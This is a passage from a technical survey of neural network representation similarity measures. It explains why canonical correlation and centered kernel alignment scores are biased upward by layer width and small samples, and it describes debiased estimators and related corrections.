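Because the chance level c = p₂/(n − 1) is known, one can rescale the mean squared correlation to (score − c)/(1 − c), which is the adjusted R² of regression. Shuffling the pairing of inputs gives a similar correction without the Gaussian assumption. Neither correction recovers a signal too weak to distinguish from noise. *Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors* (2017) studies layers that share only a few directions, with widths proportional to the sample size. If a true correlation is below a threshold, the corresponding sample correlation ends up at the upper edge of the noise. With 1,024 inputs, the threshold is about 0.58 for two 256-unit layers and 0.38 for two 128-unit layers, so doubling the width can make the same shared direction undetectable.

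### When the widths add up to more than the sample

The 513 perfect correlations in the table do not depend on any assumption about the data. Two planes through the origin of three-dimensional space must share at least a line, because 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. In the same way, two 768-dimensional subspaces of a 1,023-dimensional space must share at least

768 + 768 − 1,023 = 513

dimensions. Any direction in the shared part is both a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's, so its correlation is exactly 1. The other 255 correlations average about 0.44 for unrelated layers.

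This also means that the mean squared correlation between the two layers cannot fall below 513/768, or 0.67, whatever they contain. A researcher who finds 0.80 at this width might report strong similarity, even though unrelated layers average 0.75.

### Why no invariant score can compare very wide layers

Once both layers have at least n − 1 independent columns, each column space fills the whole space and every canonical correlation is 1. Every score that is invariant to invertible linear maps has this problem. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if X and Y both have p columns and rank n, such a score is the same for X and Z as for Y and Z, where Z is any third representation.

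X has n independent rows of length p. To prove the claim, we add p − n rows so that all p rows are independent, which gives an invertible square matrix X′. We extend Y to Y′ in the same way. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and X′A = Y′. The top n rows give XA = Y. Since multiplying by A does not change the score, X and Y have the same score against any representation.

Here Y could be an untrained network, a table of random numbers, or X itself with its rows shuffled. Centering limits the rank to n − 1, so the same result then holds with one fewer column. The theorem covers only representations of equal width, so it doesn't rule out an invariant score that differs between two widths above n. But any difference could only reflect the width itself, since all full-rank representations of the same width get the same score.

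For narrower layers, the chance level is a bias that shrinks as n grows, and one can estimate it and subtract it. A better estimator does not help in the wide case, because an exact linear map between the two representations exists on these inputs, and a score that ignores linear maps cannot distinguish them. A cross-validated score that stayed invariant would also be constant if the training and test inputs together numbered no more than p. When cross-validation does separate related from unrelated wide layers, it is because the fitting procedure favors some solutions, such as those with small weights, and that breaks the invariance.

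Using more inputs solves the problem. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) defines the mean canonical correlation for random variables instead of a finite table, which amounts to having unlimited inputs, so the invariance is harmless there. In practice, though, Kornblith and colleagues find it unnatural that a score could need more examples than were used to train the network.

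### Should a score ignore linear maps?

Even with enough inputs, it is debatable whether invariance to linear maps is desirable. One argument for it is that the next layer can undo a linear map. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) argues for it on practical grounds, because networks with different architectures have no natural alignment between their units and a score that ignores linear maps does not need one.

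Whether the next layer can undo the map depends on the architecture. In most current transformers, a normalization step divides each token's vector by its size before the next layer applies its weights. An arbitrary linear map changes the sizes of different vectors by different factors, so new weights in the next layer cannot undo it exactly.

Kornblith and colleagues also argue against the invariance because, when a network has more parameters than it needs or training stops early, the solution it reaches depends on the scale of its inputs. They add that distances between activations, which mostly reflect the large components, are useful in applications such as transferring the style of one image to another. In their transformers, the scale of features differed between attention and feed-forward sublayers, and this difference was consistent across networks. CCA could not detect it because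 rescaling individual units does not change CCA's value.

In an extreme case, two copies of the earlier 4,096-unit layer, in which ten directions hold half the variance, match perfectly on those ten directions and are unrelated on the rest. With unlimited inputs, their mean squared canonical correlation is 10/4,096, or 0.002. If they instead match on everything except those ten, it is 0.998. This mean is a sensible measure of how many of one layer's directions can be recovered from the other, but a poor measure of how similarly the two networks organize their inputs, which is usually what researchers want to know.

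### SVCCA and the variance threshold

Raghu and colleagues proposed singular vector CCA (SVCCA) to keep low-variance noise out of the comparison. It finds the principal components of each layer, keeps the largest ones that together explain 99% of the variance, and runs CCA on them. The score is the mean correlation.

The SVCCA paper gave evidence that most directions are dispensable. In a fully connected layer of 512 units, keeping only the 25 leading directions that SVCCA found gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer, with no retraining. The theorem does not apply to SVCCA because SVCCA is only partly invariant, since a linear map that changes which components pass the threshold can change the score.

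The number of components that pass still varies with width, by an amount that depends on how fast the variances fall:

| Variance of the i-th component | Components kept at width 1,024 | Components kept at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all i | 1,014 | 4,056 |
| Proportional to 1/i | 950 | 3,748 |
| Proportional to 1/i² | 57 | 60 |

The number of directions kept by the 99% rule hardly depends on width when the spectrum is steep, but is nearly proportional to width when it is shallow. This affects the chance level because the larger of the two numbers kept replaces p₂ in the formula. With 100,000 inputs and the 1/i spectrum, the chance level of the mean squared correlation is about 0.01 at the smaller width and 0.04 at the larger. With few inputs, the rule hardly lowers the chance level. For an early convolutional layer with 65,536 independent columns of equal variance and 1,024 inputs,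 the rule keeps about 99% of the 1,023 available directions, and two unrelated layers score about 0.99.

The definition of the threshold is also ambiguous. Raghu and colleagues describe it as 99% of the variance, but the formula in their appendix sums singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. For the 1/i² spectrum at a width of 4,096, summing singular values keeps 3,748 components and summing variances keeps 60, so two studies that both report "SVCCA at 99%" can have chance levels that differ sixtyfold.

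Truncation also does not fix everything it was meant to fix. Raghu and colleagues describe a layer A with 50 dimensions and two layers, B and C, with 200 dimensions each. B and C both contain all 50 of A's directions, but the other 150 are noise in B and useful features in C. CCA gives the same correlations for A and B as for A and C. If the noise has low variance, truncation reduces B to 50 components and leaves C at 200. But the score is averaged over the dimensions of the smaller layer, so it is still 1 for both pairs. The difference shows only in the number of components kept, which is a good reason to report that number.

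One can instead keep a fixed number of components. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) keeps ten from each representation, and *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) keeps three when it compares a model with brain recordings. With ten components, the chance level of the mean squared correlation is 10/(n − 1) at any width. However, the share of variance they hold varies between layers. Ten components hold half the variance of the 4,096-unit layer in the worked example, but only 0.24% of a layer with equal variances, where the choice of components is essentially arbitrary. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a range of variance thresholds in their layer-matching test, and none worked.

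### PWCCA and its weights

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, kept all the correlations but averaged them differently. They compared a layer during training with the same layer at the end, and found that many of the canonical correlations kept changing long after the network's accuracy had settled. They regarded the directions that drifted as noise that lowers a plain average, since the directions that stabilized early remained stable.

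Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activity. If h_i is the i-th canonical direction, expressed as a column of n values, and x_j is the j-th unit of X, the weight is

α_i = |⟨h_i, x_1⟩| + … + |⟨h_i, x_p₁⟩|

and the score is the weighted average of the ρ_i. In a synthetic test with shared signal and unshared noise, the plain mean fell sharply as the share of noise dimensions rose, while PWCCA hardly changed. SVCCA was in between.

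Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the inner products and the correlations turns PWCCA into the share of X's variance that a linear regression on Y explains. For the two layers that agree only on their ten large directions, this squared version gives 0.50 instead of 0.002, which seems much closer to the truth. Unsquared PWCCA takes its weights from only one of the layers, so swapping the layers or rotating the one that supplies the weights can change the score.

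When Y is unrelated Gaussian data, PWCCA has exactly the same chance level as the mean correlation, 0.81 for two 768-unit layers and 1,024 inputs. The canonical directions of X are then a random rotation of its column space, so a direction with a large weight is no more likely than any other to have a high or low correlation. Once Y has n − 1 independent columns, every correlation is 1, so PWCCA is 1 whatever the weights are.

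The best-known result obtained with PWCCA is that wider networks learn more similar representations. Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at several widths and found that the networks in the wider groups were more similar to each other. They compared a random subset of 128 filters from the final layer at every width, which holds the chance level constant, so a higher chance level in the wider networks can't explain the trend.

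Subsampling also introduces a bias, which probably works against their finding. Kang and colleagues show that measuring only some of the units in a population lowers CCA with a fixed number of components, because the principal components of the sample mix several components of the full population. A subset of 128 filters is a smaller part of a wide layer than of a narrow one, so subsampling should have lowered similarity more for the wide networks, yet they still scored higher. To correct for this bias, Kang and colleagues propose assuming that the population's eigenvalues follow a power law, estimating the exponent, calculating how much mixing to expect and solving for the similarity before mixing. This method can recover only the leading components, because the others mix too thoroughly.

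### Regularized CCA on held-out inputs

Another repair is canonical ridge, a form of CCA from the 1970s that penalizes large weights and so discourages reliance on low-variance directions. Kornblith and colleagues show that, with suitable normalization, its score moves from the mean squared correlation at zero penalty to linear CKA as the penalty on both layers grows. They advise against it for exploring networks, because choosing the penalty by cross-validation takes a lot of computation and the penalty makes it less clear what "similar" means.

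Researchers now use CCA in a form that avoids the inflated chance level. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) compares sets of movie features that differ in dimension. It fits regularized CCA on two thirds of the data, splitting that part again to choose among 11 penalties, and reports the correlation of the first pair of directions on the remaining third. It keeps neighboring time points together when it splits the data, so that slow changes in the movie don't leak from the training set into the test set.

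Unrelated features have an average held-out correlation of about zero at any width, since directions that fit noise in one part of the data do not fit the noise in another. Width now biases the score downward. A wider layer has more weights to estimate from the same inputs, so the fitted directions are less accurate and the held-out correlation falls further below the true one. A stronger penalty reduces this bias only if the shared signal lies in high-variance directions. Using only the first canonical pair also makes the score insensitive to how much two layers share. Two language models that both encode text length could score close to 1 even if they shared nothing else.

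## Why centered kernel alignment is above zero for unrelated representations

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is unchanged by rotations but not by arbitrary linear maps, so it can still distinguish very wide layers when canonical correlation cannot. But its chance level isn't zero either. Two unrelated layers can score 0.01 or 0.9, depending on the number of inputs and how many directions the layers' variance is spread across.

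### Two formulas for one score

Let X and Y be two representations of the same n inputs, with each column's mean subtracted. The n × n table K = XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of inputs in the first layer, and L = YYᵀ does the same for the second. A dot product is large when two inputs have long activations that point the same way, so it serves as a measure of similarity. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers:

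CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The sums run over every i and j, including the cases where i = j.

Kornblith and colleagues point out that the numerator equals the sum of the squared dot products between the columns of X and the columns of Y. The same score therefore comes from comparing units instead of inputs:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. Apart from a factor of n − 1, XᵀY lists the covariance of every unit in one layer with every unit in the other. With unlimited inputs, CKA is zero only if no unit in one layer correlates with any unit in the other. In practice one can use whichever formula is cheaper. With 1,024 inputs and two layers of 65,536 units, K has about a million entries and XᵀY has more than four billion.

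The sum of the squared covariances is the linear case of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. Other cases replace the dot product with another similarity function, or kernel. CKA divides by the HSIC of each layer with itself, so that the scale of the activations cancels:

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

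Statisticians have known linear CKA since 1976 as the RV coefficient, which extends the squared correlation to whole tables of variables. Linear CKA is also close to representational similarity analysis (RSA), the standard method in neuroscience, which usually compares tables of distances between inputs. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that the two are identical if RSA uses squared Euclidean distances, centers both tables and compares them by cosine. Without the centering, the RSA score has its own lower limit, because distances are never negative. For three inputs in two dimensions, it cannot fall below 1/3. The equivalence does not cover the common versions of RSA that compare distances by rank.

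### The chance level

Suppose the rows of X and Y are independent draws from Gaussian distributions with mean zero, and the two layers are unrelated. For the first layer, let T₁ be the sum of the covariance eigenvalues and S₁ the sum of their squares, so its effective dimension is d₁ = T₁²/S₁. Define T₂, S₂ and d₂ in the same way for the second layer.

Each diagonal entry Kᵢᵢ of K is the squared length of input i's activations, which is always positive and averages T₁. An off-diagonal entry Kᵢⱼ, for two different inputs, is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages zero, and its variance is S₁.

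In the numerator of CKA, the products KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ average zero when i and j are different inputs, because the layers are unrelated. The n diagonal products average T₁T₂ each, so the expected numerator is nT₁T₂.

In the denominator, each of the n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries of K contributes S₁ on average, and each of the n diagonal entries contributes T₁² + 2S₁. The expected sum of squares is

n(n − 1)S₁ + n(T₁² + 2S₁) = nT₁² × (1 + (n + 1)/d₁)

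and L gives the same expression with T₂ and d₂. Dividing the expected numerator by the square root of the product of the two expected sums gives the chance level:

1 / √((1 + (n + 1)/d₁) × (1 + (n + 1)/d₂))

This is an approximation, since the average of a ratio is not exactly the ratio of the averages. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approximation in a more general setting and reports that it predicts simulated averages accurately, often even for small samples. Subtracting the sample means changes n + 1 to n, which makes little difference.

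For two layers with the same effective dimension d, the formula reduces to d/(d + n + 1). If all p units are independent and have equal variance, d equals p.

| Effective dimension of both layers | 1,024 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 40 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
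| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.08 |

When two layers have different effective dimensions, the chance level is the geometric mean of their values. With 1,024 inputs, layers with effective dimensions of 128 and 8,192 have values of 0.11 and 0.89, so the chance level is √(0.11 × 0.89), or about 0.31.

The formula with covariances gives the same result. Gröger and colleagues prove that for unrelated layers whose units are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the squared sample covariances between the layers add up to p₁p₂/(n − 1) on average. With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units per layer, there are about a million of these covariances. Their true values are all zero, but the sample values are slightly off, and squaring keeps the errors from canceling, so the squares add up to about 1,025. The same sum within one layer is about 2,050, half of which is also sampling error, so CKA is about 0.50.

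At very large widths, centered kernel alignment is above zero because of distance concentration. The representations of all inputs have nearly the same length and are nearly perpendicular to each other, so K and L are both nearly constant on the diagonal and nearly zero elsewhere. They match because neither contains much information about which inputs are similar.

### Effective dimension and preprocessing

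The number of units affects the chance level only through the effective dimension. With 1,024 inputs, the earlier example of a 4,096-unit layer with an effective dimension of 40 has a chance level of 0.04, while a layer of 4,096 independent units with equal variance has a chance level of 0.80. CCA would give 1 for both layers.

So a wider layer does not necessarily have a higher chance level. If the variances of the principal components fall as 1/i, going from 1,024 to 4,096 units raises the effective dimension only from 34 to 48 and the chance level from 0.03 to 0.04. The chance level also varies within a transformer of constant width. In the model Oskin measured, it would be about 0.01 for the middle layers and at least 0.06 for the last layer, again with 1,024 inputs.

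Preprocessing can affect the CKA score more than the choice of model does. With 1,024 inputs, the dominant unit in Llama-3.1 alone is enough to keep the chance level below 0.01. Removing that unit, clipping its values or standardizing all units can greatly increase the effective dimension, and this raises the biased score. Two papers that treat outliers differently can therefore report different CKA values for the same pair of models, even if the shared content is the same.

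The chance level is easy to compute for any dataset. Averaged over every possible shuffling of the pairs, CKA is exactly

√(d̂₁ × d̂₂) / (n − 1)

where d̂₁ and d̂₂ are the effective dimensions measured on the same n inputs. This does not require Gaussian data. The measured values are the right ones to use here, despite their downward bias in small samples. For 4,096 independent units of equal variance, the measured value of about 819 gives 819/1,023, which is the 0.80 in the table.

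### Layers that share real signal

The bias does not go away when two layers are related. Let c₁ and c₂ be the values of d/(d + n + 1) for the two layers. Repeating the derivation with shared signal gives

expected CKA ≈ √(c₁c₂) + √((1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)) × true CKA

where the true CKA is the value with unlimited inputs. The first term is the chance level. The second shows that limited data also compresses differences between scores, because it multiplies the true value by a number below 1.

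Gröger and colleagues analyze a case in which two layers of equal width share part of the variance of every unit. If they share half, the true CKA is 0.25 at any width. With 1,024 inputs, the expected score is 0.33 at a width of 128, 0.62 at 1,024 and 0.92 at 8,192. They prove that for any fixed number of inputs, the score tends to 1 as the width grows, whatever the true value is.

Subtracting the chance level c is therefore not enough. At a width of 8,192, it would turn a score of 0.92 into 0.03 instead of 0.25. When the effective dimensions are equal, the right correction is (score − c)/(1 − c), as for the mean squared canonical correlation. However, at a width of 8,192, this correction turns an error of 0.01 in the raw score into an error of 0.09.

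### Removing the diagonal

The derivation also shows how to fix the problem, because only the diagonal contributes to the expected numerator when the layers are unrelated. Chun and colleagues explain that HSIC is defined as an average over pairs of independently drawn inputs, but the usual estimate also includes the diagonal terms, which pair each input with itself.

The simplest fix, used by the modified RV coefficient, is to center the tables and then set their diagonals to zero. Some bias remains. Every row of a centered table sums to zero, so removing the positive diagonal leaves entries that are negative on average. Unrelated layers share this negative average, which keeps their expected score above zero. For layers of p independent units with equal variance, compared on n inputs, the chance level is about p/(p + n²). At a width of 4,096, that is a negligible 0.004 with 1,024 inputs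 but 0.29 with 100.

An estimator that Song and colleagues published in 2007 avoids this by removing the diagonal first. Let K̃ and L̃ be the tables of dot products with zeros on the diagonal, let aᵢ and bᵢ be the sums of their i-th rows, and let A and B be the sums of all their entries. The unbiased estimate of HSIC is

[Σ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ − 2/(n − 2) × Σ aᵢbᵢ + AB/((n − 1)(n − 2))] / (n(n − 3))

The second and third terms provide the centering without pairing any input with itself. The formula requires at least four inputs. Debiased CKA uses this estimate for all three HSIC values in the ratio.

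An equivalent method is to U-center the zero-diagonal tables, which is a slightly modified form of centering, and take the cosine between them. Since debiased CKA is a cosine, it ranges from −1 to 1. The true value of linear CKA cannot be negative, so a negative result reflects sampling noise and does not mean the two layers are opposites.

For independently drawn inputs, the chance level of debiased CKA is exactly zero at any width. Shuffling the inputs of one layer rearranges the entries of its table without changing the table's length, so the denominator stays the same. The off-diagonal entries of a U-centered table sum to zero, so the numerator averages to zero over all shuffles. The score for related layers can still be slightly biased, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased, but Chun and colleagues found that this bias was small in their simulations and brain data.

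The noise in debiased CKA is also small. For unrelated Gaussian layers, its standard deviation is about √2/n, where n is the number of inputs, regardless of width. This gives 0.0014 with 1,024 inputs, 0.014 with 100 and nearly 0.08 with 20. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026), three real image classifiers scored between 0.00002 and 0.00054 with 2,048 inputs in shuffled order, all within one standard deviation (0.0007) of zero.

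CKA scores can be much noisier for related layers than for unrelated ones, especially if the related layers share only a few directions. In the extreme case, each layer has a single direction and CKA is the square of an ordinary correlation. If the true CKA is 0.25, the standard deviation of the score is about 0.75/√n, or 0.075 with 100 inputs and 0.023 with 1,024. With 100 inputs, a difference of 0.05 between two models could then easily be noise, even though a score of 0.05 would be clear evidence that two layers are related.

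Debiased CKA estimates the score that unlimited inputs would give, so if that score depends on width, the debiased score does too. In the earlier example of two layers that share 500 directions, the wider pair would still score higher. Debiasing also doesn't correct for recording only some of a population's units, which Chun and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

### Random matrices and brain recordings

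Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the correction on brain recordings, where the bias is likely to be large because there are often fewer inputs than columns. Published comparisons of brains with neural networks were still using the biased version.

In their first test, which used random numbers, Murphy and colleagues compared a fixed table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with unrelated tables of 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Biased CKA rose steadily with the number of columns, while debiased CKA and the modified RV coefficient stayed near zero. The formula for the chance level gives a rise from 0.07 to 0.71. Murphy and colleagues write that random data can drive biased CKA to its maximum, but this requires both tables to have many more columns than rows. Their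 fixed table has as many columns as rows, so the score levels off at 0.71.

They then used brain recordings from people looking at photographs of objects. The functional MRI (fMRI) data covered three people and 720 images, and the magnetoencephalography (MEG) data three people and 1,854 images. They compared the layers of two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with the original recordings, with recordings shuffled so that they no longer matched the images, and with random numbers.

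Biased CKA was high for the random numbers. For the real recordings, it rose from the early layers to the late ones in both networks, and it rose in the same way after shuffling. The fMRI scores were only slightly higher in the original order than in the shuffled order, and the MEG scores were the same in both. The rise must therefore come from the chance level rather than from anything about the brain, presumably because the later layers have a higher effective dimension on these images.

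Debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled data. It was slightly positive for the fMRI recordings in their original order and showed no alignment for MEG. Unlike biased CKA, it also recovered a pattern known from earlier work, in which early visual areas of the brain best match early layers and later areas best match later layers.

Differences in size between brain areas add to the problem. The primary visual cortex had 997 measurement points (voxels) on average, while a face-selective area in the left hemisphere had 112. If the voxels were independent, the larger area would score about twice as high as the smaller one against any unrelated layer.

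Murphy and colleagues also noticed that biased CKA gave different values for shuffled recordings and random numbers, even when the random numbers had the same mean and standard deviation for each voxel. They suggest that biased CKA detects a general structure typical of brain responses. A simpler explanation is that real recordings have a lower effective dimension because nearby voxels are correlated, whereas the random numbers were independent across voxels.

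They suspect that the debiased scores were small because 720 images are too few, but a small sample should make debiased CKA more variable, not lower. Measurement noise seems a more likely cause, since it adds variance to the recordings that no network layer could share.

### Noise that raises the score

Language models can produce the same error. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described by 1,024 image captions. They compared its activations with those of DINOv2, an image model, for the actual images. Averaging Qwen's activations over all generated tokens gave a better match than using the activations from any single token.

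Averaging also removes noise, so they checked whether that alone could explain the improvement. They added random noise of equal strength in every direction to the averaged activations, 100 times. The noise raised the biased CKA score, although it contained no information about the images. This increase is expected from the chance level, because noise spread evenly over all directions raises the effective dimension. They also report inflated biased scores for shuffled captions and images.

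Under debiased CKA, noise lowered the score when the captions matched the images but had little effect when Wang and colleagues shuffled the pairs. They used debiased CKA for their main results, including scores of 0.41 for the averaged generated tokens and 0.18 for the averaged prompt tokens. Biased scores for these two averages would have been hard to compare, because averaging over different sets of tokens can change the effective dimension as well as the content.

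### How many inputs are enough

The number of inputs needed to keep the chance level of biased CKA low depends on the effective dimension. Keeping it below 0.05 takes about 19 inputs per effective dimension, and keeping it below 0.01 takes about 99. A layer with an effective dimension of 40 therefore needs about 760 inputs for the first threshold and 4,000 for the second. A layer of 4,096 independent units with equal variance needs about 78,000 and 406,000.

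Debiased CKA needs only enough inputs to limit noise and represent the dataset. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) compared 64 vision models on samples of 1,000 to 40,000 ImageNet images, with equal numbers from each of the 1,000 classes. Linear CKA hardly changed beyond 10,000 images. CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel, which depends mainly on an input's close neighbors, needed 30,000 to level off and still varied slightly more from sample to sample.

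A CKA score can be biased even if it barely changes as inputs are added. With an effective dimension of 200, the chance level of biased CKA is 0.020 with 10,000 inputs and 0.010 with 20,000. Someone who doubled the sample from 10,000 to 20,000 would see the score change by at most 0.01 and might conclude that it had converged.

Large samples are also impractical because the table of similarities has n² entries, or ten billion for 100,000 inputs. A common solution is to compute the three HSIC values on small batches, average each over the batches, and then compute the ratio from the averages. This works well with the unbiased estimator. With the biased one, each batch has the bias of a small sample, and averaging does not reduce it. For layers with an effective dimension of 1,024 and batches of 256 inputs, the chance level is then 0.80 regardless of the number of batches.

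The correction hardly matters when n is far above the effective dimension, or when the layers are so similar that CKA is already close to 1 and bias can't raise it much. Armenta's main experiment met both conditions. It compared the last hidden layer of each image classifier with a copy whose units had been rescaled without changing the network's output. The layers had 1,024 or 2,048 units, the sample had 25,000 images, and debiased CKA was between 0.90 and 0.94. Even if all the units had been independent with equal variance, biased CKA would have exceeded debiased CKA by less than 0.01.

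## What else moves centered kernel alignment

Debiased CKA averages zero for unrelated layers at any width, but two pairs of related layers can still score differently even if they have equally much in common. The score also depends on dominant directions, the structure of the inputs, the number of units recorded and the choice of kernel, and the effect of each can change with width.

### Dominant directions

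Linear CKA has a third formula, which Kang and colleagues use in their analysis. Let λᵢ be the variance of principal component i in one layer, μⱼ the variance of component j in the other, and mᵢⱼ the squared correlation between the two components over the inputs. Then

CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼmᵢⱼ / √(Σ λᵢ² × Σ μⱼ²)

CKA weights each pair of components by the product of their variances. In the earlier 4,096-unit layer, ten directions account for half the variance but 99.8% of the sum of squared variances. With unlimited inputs, two copies of this layer that match only on those ten directions have a CKA of 0.998, and two copies that match on all directions except those ten have a CKA of 0.002. The mean squared canonical correlation is 0.002 in the first case and 0.998 in the second.

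Some language models are more extreme than this. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) reports that two components held 98 to 99.8% of the variance in the middle layers of four transformers, but only 10 to 20% in Mamba, which is not a transformer. At 98%, the other components together contribute less than 0.1% of the sum of squared variances, so CKA between two such transformers mostly measures whether their top two components match.

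Strong activity that is irrelevant to the task can also dominate CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) compares a representation with a copy that has strong, independent noise in many additional directions. CKA between them falls to about √(d/n), where d is the effective dimension of the original and n is the number of inputs. For d = 40 and n = 1,024, CKA is about 0.2, although the copy still contains the whole original. That is the chance level for biased CKA, so the debiased score would be close to zero. A wider layer has more room for such activity.

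### Moving some of the inputs

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a layer with a copy in which they had moved some of the inputs a distance c in one direction. Let ρ be the share of inputs they left in place and d the layer's effective dimension. They proved that as c grows, linear CKA between the layer and the copy approaches

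ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of the inputs left in place‖² / (mean of ‖x‖² over all inputs) × √d

When c is large, nearly all the copy's variance lies along the direction of the move, so its table of similarities depends almost entirely on which inputs moved. The limit of centered kernel alignment as c grows therefore measures how well the split between moved and unmoved inputs describes the original layer. If only one typical input out of 10,000 moves and the effective dimension is 40, the limit is 0.0006.

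In the earlier example of two equal clusters with centers 4 apart, CKA approaches η√d as one cluster moves far away, where η is the share of variance originally between the clusters. This limit is 0.63 at a width of 16, 0.12 at 1,024 and 0.06 at 4,096. The same change lowers CKA much more in wider layers because the split between the clusters originally accounted for a smaller share of their variance.

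Classes can remain linearly separable after any such move. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum w·x for each class, and moving an input by c in direction v changes that sum by c(w·v), which is zero if v is perpendicular to w. A ten-class classifier has ten weight vectors, so a layer of 1,024 units has at least 1,014 independent directions in which inputs can move without changing the classifier's output. The number of these directions grows with width, but training does not necessarily move inputs along them.

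Davari and colleagues recorded the representations of 10,000 images in the last layer before the output of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They then moved a subset of these representations in a direction that did not cross the class boundaries. CKA between the original and altered sets fell to nearly zero, while one linear classifier still classified both with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of a single image also lowered CKA greatly, but only when it was moved much farther.

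Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce chosen CKA values between their layers while keeping their outputs the same. Wide versions of the ResNet-34 image classifier normally have a characteristic pattern of high similarity between layers. They trained networks of two, four and five times the standard width to show the standard network's pattern instead, and accuracy stayed between 93.2% and 94.1%, compared with 93.7% to 93.9% before. So the wide networks' usual pattern is not necessary for their performance. It may still correctly describe how wide networks organize their inputs after ordinary training, and Davari and colleagues say many applications may never encounter the problematic changes.

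A large shift in CKA is most worrying when it occurs at one width and not another. Earlier work traced the high similarity between late layers of large networks to a few dominant inputs. Recomputing CKA without the inputs that have the largest activation norms is a check for this that takes little compute.

### What untrained networks have in common

CKA can also be high when networks have learned nothing in common. Davari and colleagues found high scores between the early layers of three image classifiers, one trained normally, one trained on random labels and one untrained, although their filters looked very different.

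*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) attributes such scores to the inputs. Two images with similar pixels tend to have similar activations in the early layers of almost any network, so the similarity tables of two networks both resemble the table for the pixels, and therefore each other.

Their correction removes the part of each table that the pixels predict. Let K₀ be the table of similarities between the raw inputs and K the table for a layer. They fit K = αK₀ + residual by least squares, which gives

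α = Σ K₀ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σ K₀ᵢⱼ²

and keep the residual K − αK₀. The residual can have negative eigenvalues, which a table of dot products cannot have, so they set those to zero and rescale. They then compute CKA between the two corrected tables. The corrected score is still invariant to rotation and uniform scaling.

The first example compared two random networks, made by adding strong noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18. Their first layers had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. After the correction, CKA fell to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair.

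This example used only 20 images and the biased estimator, so the corrected scores are hard to interpret. With 20 inputs, two unrelated tables with a measured effective dimension of 8 score 0.42 on average by chance. A larger test by Cui and colleagues is more convincing. They compared 50 pairs of random networks with 50 pairs in which one network was trained on ImageNet and the other on CIFAR-10. Averaged over the network's blocks, 24% of the trained pairs scored significantly higher than the random pairs with CKA, and 50% did with the corrected version. In the third and fourth blocks, the correction raised the share from none to all. Beyond the fourth block, neither score separated the two groups.

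The effect of the inputs can grow with width even without training. Suppose each unit of a layer is a random weighted sum of the input's components. With unlimited inputs, CKA between two such layers of width p is about

p / (p + d + 1)

where d is the effective dimension of the inputs. For d = 40, this is 0.76 at a width of 128, 0.96 at 1,024 and 0.99 at 4,096. The wider layers really are more alike, since each is a more faithful copy of the input, but neither has learned anything.

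Whether to remove this similarity depends on the question. If two networks both keep the arrangement of the pixels, they do arrange these images alike, and a researcher measuring how similarly they treat the images should count that. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the input structure is worth keeping in some neuroscience applications. The regression is better suited to studying what training added, although it also removes anything a network has learned that happens to correlate with pixel similarity.

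The correction matters most when comparing CKA across datasets, because each dataset has its own input structure. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model on four languages and compared each version with the original on text in that language. CKA should be higher for languages closer to English, which had the most text of the 100 languages in the original training data. The average rank correlation between CKA and language similarity was −0.23 before the correction and 0.72 after it, although four languages are very few for a rank correlation. On a single dataset, they expect the correction to leave most conclusions unchanged. When they tested how well CKA between image classifiers predicts differences in accuracy on corrupted images, the correction raised the correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

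### Agreement about categories

Trained networks also agree on broad categories, which pixel similarity captures poorly. If a set of images contains dogs, cars and furniture, any competent classifier separates the three groups. *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, an entry in a 2026 challenge run by the Re-Align workshop, explains the effect on CKA by splitting a representation into category means M and deviations W from those means:

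X = M + W

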